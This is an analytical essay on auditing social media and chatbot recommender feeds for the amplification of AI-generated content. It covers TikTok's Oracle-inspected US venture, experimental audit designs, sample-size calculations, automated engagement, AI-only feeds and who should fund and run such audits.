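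### TikTok's American inspector

The United States has arranged for an outside company to inspect one recommender system, TikTok's. A 2024 law required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to give up control of the American app or face a ban. In January 2026, a joint venture took over the US business. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX each own 15%, and ByteDance keeps 19.9%.

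Under its announced terms, the venture retrains the recommendation algorithm on American users' data, and Oracle stores the algorithm in its cloud. As the "trusted security partner", Oracle also checks whether the venture is keeping to its national security terms and continuously reviews the source code, which gives it more access to code than any academic has had.

Oracle's task is to make sure that a foreign government can't reach Americans' data or manipulate their feeds. It would therefore have no reason to measure whether a feed had filled up with AI-generated videos because people watched them to the end. Oracle also part-owns the business it inspects and sells it cloud services. The DSA's audit rules, by contrast, bar a firm from auditing a platform to which it has sold related services.

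The venture promised transparency reports and outside certification of its security practices. Its announcement didn't commit Oracle to publishing its reviews, and it gave researchers no access to the algorithm. The public might learn that an inspection took place but not what the inspectors found about the feed.

The retraining also makes the earlier American audits out of date. Ibrahim and colleagues studied TikTok's US feed in 2024, and Pecher and colleagues ran their last four accounts in the month the venture took over. Anyone who wants to know how the new system treats AI-generated videos will have to train new accounts or persuade American users to donate their viewing histories.

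## What a full audit of AI-generated content would need

Twitter's holdout experiment assigned people to feeds at random and recorded what they saw, but it didn't look for AI-generated posts. AI Forensics identified such posts carefully but had no second feed for comparison. A full audit would have to combine these methods on one platform at the same time.

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a short-video app's ranked feed shows people a larger share of AI-generated posts than a chronological feed would. The most convincing test is for the company to randomly assign users to one feed or the other for several months. A third group should see random recent uploads, because comparing the ranked feed with a chronological baseline and with a random one can give opposite answers. If the company won't run the experiment, researchers can compare the feeds using their own test accounts, though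 simulated users have weaknesses.

An audit that compares a ranked feed with a chronological one should report the number of AI-generated posts people see as well as their share of the feed, because people may see far fewer posts in the chronological feed. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, says engagement can fall by half on such a feed (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). Suppose people see 200 posts a day in the ranked feed, 10% of them AI-generated, and 100 a day in the chronological feed, 8% of them AI-generated. Amplification measured by share is +25%, but each person sees 20 AI posts a day in the ranked feed and 8 in the chronological one. More companies may soon have to offer a chronological feed, as the same article reports that Australia is consulting on requiring one. However, an optional setting gives weaker evidence than random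 assignment, since people who turn ranking off may differ from those who don't.

### The records to request

| Record | What it would answer |
|---|---|
| Impressions of each post, by feed, user and date | What share of each feed is AI-generated, and for whom |
| Source of each AI mark (metadata, watermark, uploader or classifier) | How reliably the company identifies AI content, and whether this differs between feeds |
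| Ranking scores | Whether AI posts gain because the ranker scores them higher or because the shortlist contains more of them |
| Annotations by AI models, such as Grok's slop score | Whether the platform's own judgment of a post changes its reach |
| Experiment group and settings | Which version of the ranking produced each impression |

Auditors would need to know the exact feed each impression came from. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023), a guide to audits under the DSA, notes that YouTube recommends content through at least six features, including the homepage, search, autoplay and Shorts. Combining their data could hide strong amplification in one of them. Auditors would also need a code standing in for the user in each impression, so they could tell whether a few people saw most of the AI posts.

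The source of the mark now affects reach directly. On 2 December 2026, Instagram and Facebook announced that they would limit the reach of realistic AI-generated posts without a label (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*). Creators can make a post eligible for recommendation again by disclosing their use of AI or winning a review. Obviously unreal material, such as cartoon dramas about fruit, is exempt. Two equally popular AI videos could therefore have very different reach, and an average across both would hide the difference.

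An audit would also need to account for dates, because one that covered the whole year would combine several policies. When Instagram launched an "AI creator" label in May, it said the label wouldn't affect distribution. MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label* describes a later rule under which profiles built around an AI persona lose recommendations unless they add a label.

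Ranking scores would help explain why AI posts gain or lose reach. Bekavac and Mayer suggest asking X to score matched posts with the author's verification status switched on and off. The same test would work for the slop score. If a set of posts had an average ranking score of 0.30 with a neutral slop score and 0.27 with the real one, the slop score would be lowering ranking scores by 10%. Researchers would need the stored annotations, their error rates, and the live settings that decide which annotations affect ranking.

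Companies often run several versions of a feed at once, so auditors would need each user's experiment group to know which rules applied to that user. X's 2025 code includes an option, off by default, to multiply the ranking weights by random factors that vary by user and day. If X has used it, the logs may already contain a natural experiment. Researchers could check whether people saw more AI-generated posts on days when, for example, predicted replies counted for more.

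Other companies have tested measures aimed at AI content. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a comparison of platforms' rules, quotes an announcement by the programming forum Stack Overflow about one such test. One version reduced the number of posts flagged as AI-generated, with no significant effect on answer rates. The test's records could show whether people posted less AI text or just disguised it better.

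### How many posts and how many people

Suppose the chronological feed is 8% AI-generated, and the audit should be able to detect a ranked feed that is 10% AI-generated. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and want an 80% chance of finding one that does (the test's power). If all impressions were independent, the number needed from each feed would be

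$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times [p_1(1 - p_1) + p_2(1 - p_2)]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The square brackets contain the random variation in the two feeds, 0.08 × 0.92 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.1636. The bottom line is the difference squared, 0.02² = 0.0004. The result is 7.84 × 0.1636 / 0.0004, or about 3,200 impressions per feed. Detecting a gap half as large, 8% against 9%, would take nearly four times as many.

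But impressions aren't independent, because one person's feed tends to contain similar posts. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample by the design effect:

$$D = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

m is the number of posts per user, and ρ is the within-user correlation. ρ is 0 if one user's posts are no more alike than different users' posts, and 1 if each user sees either only AI posts or no AI posts. With 100 posts per user and a correlation of 0.05, D is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. The audit then needs about 19,000 impressions per feed, or 191 users.

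An audit would gain more from recruiting more users than from recording more posts from each one. Even with 500 posts per user, it would need about 167 users per feed, and no number of posts would bring this below about 160.

The assumed correlation of 0.05 may be too low. Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026), in *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, ran 30 new TikTok accounts for a week and recorded 8,727 recommended videos. Mental health videos made up about 45% of daily recommendations for accounts that engaged with them, and 11–20% for accounts that avoided them or watched passively. If AI content varied similarly, making up 45% of the feed for half of all users and 15% for the other half, the correlation would be about 0.11, and the audit would need about twice as many users.

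Jamie and colleagues deliberately made their accounts behave differently, so real users' feeds may vary less. But the X audit by Morosini and colleagues also suggests strong clustering. Their confidence interval for the amplification of toxic posts was about twice as wide as a correlation of 0.05 would imply for a sample of that size. A pilot study should estimate the correlation before anyone fixes the sample at 191 users.

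Rare kinds of content need far larger samples because precision depends mainly on how many AI posts the sample contains. Suppose AI videos of fake doctors make up 0.1% of the chronological feed and 0.125% of the ranked feed, which is again an amplification of +25%. In a feed with 8% AI content, 3,200 impressions include about 260 AI posts, but at 0.1% they include about three. To collect a similar number, the audit would need about 282,000 independent impressions per feed by the same formula, 88 times as many as before. With the same clustering as before, that means about 16,800 users per feed. A company with its own logs could easily get that many, but most outside researchers could not.

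### Automated engagement and posts written for the ranker

Generative models can also influence a feed through automated accounts that like and reply to posts. Ranking software may count this activity as human interest. People can also use a model to write posts in whatever style ranks well.

To measure the effect of automated accounts, a company could remove the likes and replies of accounts it believes are automated, then run the ranker again on the same shortlists. If a post had 50,000 impressions and would have had 40,000 without those likes and replies, automated engagement added 25%. Rerunning the ranker can't show how people would have reacted to the changed feed, so an experiment would be better. The ranker could ignore suspected automated engagement on a random half of posts, and the company could compare the reach of the two halves. Either way, the company would count undetected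 bots as people, so it would probably underestimate the effect.

Automated engagement probably matters most soon after someone posts. Meßmer and Degeling describe how TikTok shows a new video to a small number of users before deciding whether to recommend it more widely. *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (2026) simulates a similar process, in which videos that do well enough in an early test move on to a stage of about 500 impressions, and those that keep doing well can go viral. If a video needed eight likes from its first 100 impressions to move on, three automated likes would be enough to advance a video with five real ones. An auditor should therefore compare the shares of AI-generated and human-made videos that pass each stage, with and without suspected automated engagement.

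Researchers could also use a simulation like this to get a baseline for apps without a useful chronological feed, by running the same videos through several ranking rules. The results would depend on how closely the simulated viewers resemble real ones.

Measuring how much people write for the ranker is harder, because a post doesn't show its author's aim. A change in the ranking can provide evidence. Researchers could compare the share of posts that ended with a question or another bid for replies before and after X cut the value of a predicted reply in August 2026. Suppose the share fell from 20% to 10% among AI-written posts and from 8% to 7% among human-written ones. The extra drop of 9 percentage points would suggest that people using AI had been writing for the ranker and adapted faster.

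This test uses human-written posts as the baseline, which controls for anything that affected all posts, such as an election, but not for something that affected only AI-written ones, such as a new version of a popular chatbot. X's separate penalty for fishing for replies would also complicate the comparison if it took effect at about the same time.

### Feeds filled by AI models

Some feeds contain only AI-generated content. OpenAI's Sora app, launched in fall 2025, let people share short videos they made with its model. It reached the top of Apple's App Store, but its downloads had fallen 45% by January, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close the app.

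Meta has a similar feed, Vibes, which began inside its Meta AI app. eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone ‘Vibes’ App to Compete With OpenAI’s Sora* (2026) reported a test of a separate app in February, and Social Media Today reported that it was available first in Brazil and Mexico. In June, Meta replaced the public feed in the Meta AI app with AI-written clickbait articles, according to Qué!'s *Meta AI lanza feed de noticias clickbait generado por IA* (2026). That news feed is the clearest known example of a platform's own model supplying the items in a feed. It is unclear whether either feed was still running in the same form in December.

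The usual amplification formula doesn't work for feeds that contain only AI content, such as Meta's Vibes. AI content makes up all of the ranked feed and would make up all of a chronological one, so the formula gives zero however heavily Meta promotes Vibes. Auditors can still compare ranked and chronological versions to see which topics or accounts the ranking boosts. To see whether Meta steers people toward AI content, they would need to know how often its other apps promote Vibes and what share of people's total viewing is on Vibes.

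When a model generates items on demand, auditors cannot compare what people see with a pool of uploads, posts from followed accounts or a feed in posting order, because an item may not exist until the system decides to show it. If each person gets a different article, reach per item also means little, and auditors would have to group items by topic or by the instructions that produced them. They would need those instructions and the model version, since the same request could produce a different article the next day.

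One remaining baseline is a group of randomly chosen users who never get the generated feed. Suppose people with the feed see 200 items a day, 40 of them generated, while people without it see 180 human-made items. The feed has then replaced 20 human-made items and raised the total by 20. Another baseline is the same generator without access to personal data, which would show what personalization adds. This comparison could become more important at Meta, where *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* describes an image generator, released in July 2026, that draws on Instagram for social context.

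Outsiders can also use the fixed-behavior accounts that Morosini and colleagues developed for X, because comparing accounts with each other doesn't require a chronological feed. Outsiders could test whether a generated feed shows more dubious health articles to accounts that list an older age. The same test would work on a chatbot's answers.

### Who should run the audit

Meßmer and Degeling propose that each audit start with a specific scenario that names the affected people, their relevant characteristics, the harm, the part of the platform involved and any wider effect on society. For AI-generated content, a scenario might be that people over 70 with a chronic illness repeatedly see fake doctors in the For You feed, which could weaken trust in medical advice. An auditor can test this scenario far more easily than a general risk to public health.

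They would have affected groups, users, civil society and researchers take part in every audit, whoever leads it, because they worry about "audit-washing", in which a platform uses an audit to make its practices look legitimate. They would also rate each scenario as high or normal priority instead of multiplying its probability by its severity, because they think nobody can calculate those numbers objectively for harms such as lost self-esteem.

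Solarova and colleagues object that the scenario approach still relies on conventional techniques such as code reviews, document analysis and interface tests. The objection is only partly fair, because Meßmer and Degeling also allow automated measurements of how content spreads, which could include simulated users. A bigger problem for auditing AI slop is that every scenario starts from a harm. An auditor could choose illustrators who lose their audience to AI images as the affected group, but would still have to connect that loss to a risk listed in the DSA.

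A second approach is standing access for researchers. The DSA's vetting procedure approves one project at a time, which suits a single study better than repeated audits of a feed that changes every few months. The independent intermediary that Britain's taskforce recommends could instead let accredited researchers repeat the same measurement each month. If 191 users per feed were enough, each round would need a modest amount of data.

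Somebody also has to pay for the work without controlling it. Solarova and colleagues warn of "audit capture", in which auditors come to depend on the platforms they check, and name rotating audit firms, state-funded auditors and adversarial audits as neglected alternatives. The DSA already limits a firm to ten consecutive years with one platform, but a shorter limit would reduce a firm's interest in keeping the client. State-funded auditors wouldn't depend on platforms for income, though a government might pressure them over politically sensitive findings.

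Requiring platforms to report the reach of AI content would be simpler than either approach, and Meta has shown that such reporting is possible. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports that from 1 to 29 October 2024, its "AI info" label appeared on users' screens over 1 trillion times on Instagram, over 380 billion times on Facebook and over 150 million times on Threads. The Instagram views covered more than 330 million pieces of content, an average of about 3,000 views each. Meta published the figures to report progress on a recommendation from its Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions.

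These figures are old, and they can't show amplification because Meta didn't give total views or break the numbers down by feed. A useful reporting rule would require both, plus error rates and the source of each AI mark. Without error rates, a company that went from detecting 60% of AI posts to detecting 30% could report that the reach of AI posts had halved.

The audit duty could also be extended to more chatbots. ChatGPT is subject to the DSA's yearly audits because it is designated as a very large search engine, but a chatbot that is neither designated nor part of a designated platform has no equivalent duty. Since all of a chatbot's answers are AI-generated, the audit would have to measure something other than their AI share, such as the share of machine-written pages among the chatbot's sources compared with ordinary search results for the same questions. A duty for every chatbot would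 burden small developers, so a threshold based on user numbers, as for platforms, makes sense.

### Objections to a full audit

Cost is an obstacle for outsiders. The basic design involves about 38,000 posts across two feeds. Having two people judge each post for 30 seconds each would take about 640 hours, or 16 weeks for one full-time worker. Large platforms can easily afford this, but a small research group may not be able to. Using the platform's labels would save most of the work but require a larger sample. If labels catch 30% of AI posts, the measured AI shares fall from 8% and 10% to 2.4% and 3%, and the audit needs about 11,400 independent impressions per feed instead of 3,200.

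Auditors may not be able to identify AI content reliably enough to produce meaningful results, and detection will probably get harder as generators improve. The correction for missing and mistaken labels partly addresses this problem, but its error rates are uncertain too, so auditors should report a range instead of one figure. An audit limited to posts from a platform's own generator would avoid much of the problem.

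A company that knows when an audit will take place could change its feed during the audit. Regulators could make this harder by requesting logs from randomly chosen past dates, as long as the company was required to keep a small random sample of its logs. Spammers could exploit published thresholds, but auditors can see those in confidence and publish only the results.

Privacy is a stronger objection, but measuring amplification doesn't require complete viewing histories. The company could supply two separate files. The first would list how many posts, and how many AI posts, each anonymous user saw in each feed. The second would contain a random sample of posts without user codes. Auditors could calculate the clustering from the first file and check the labels with the second.

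Companies can reasonably protect their ranking models as trade secrets, but auditors don't need a copy of a model to test it. The company could run the matched posts through its ranker while the auditor watches, and hand over only the scores. The final figure would reveal even less, because a competitor couldn't build the ranker from knowing that a feed shows 25% more AI content than its baseline.
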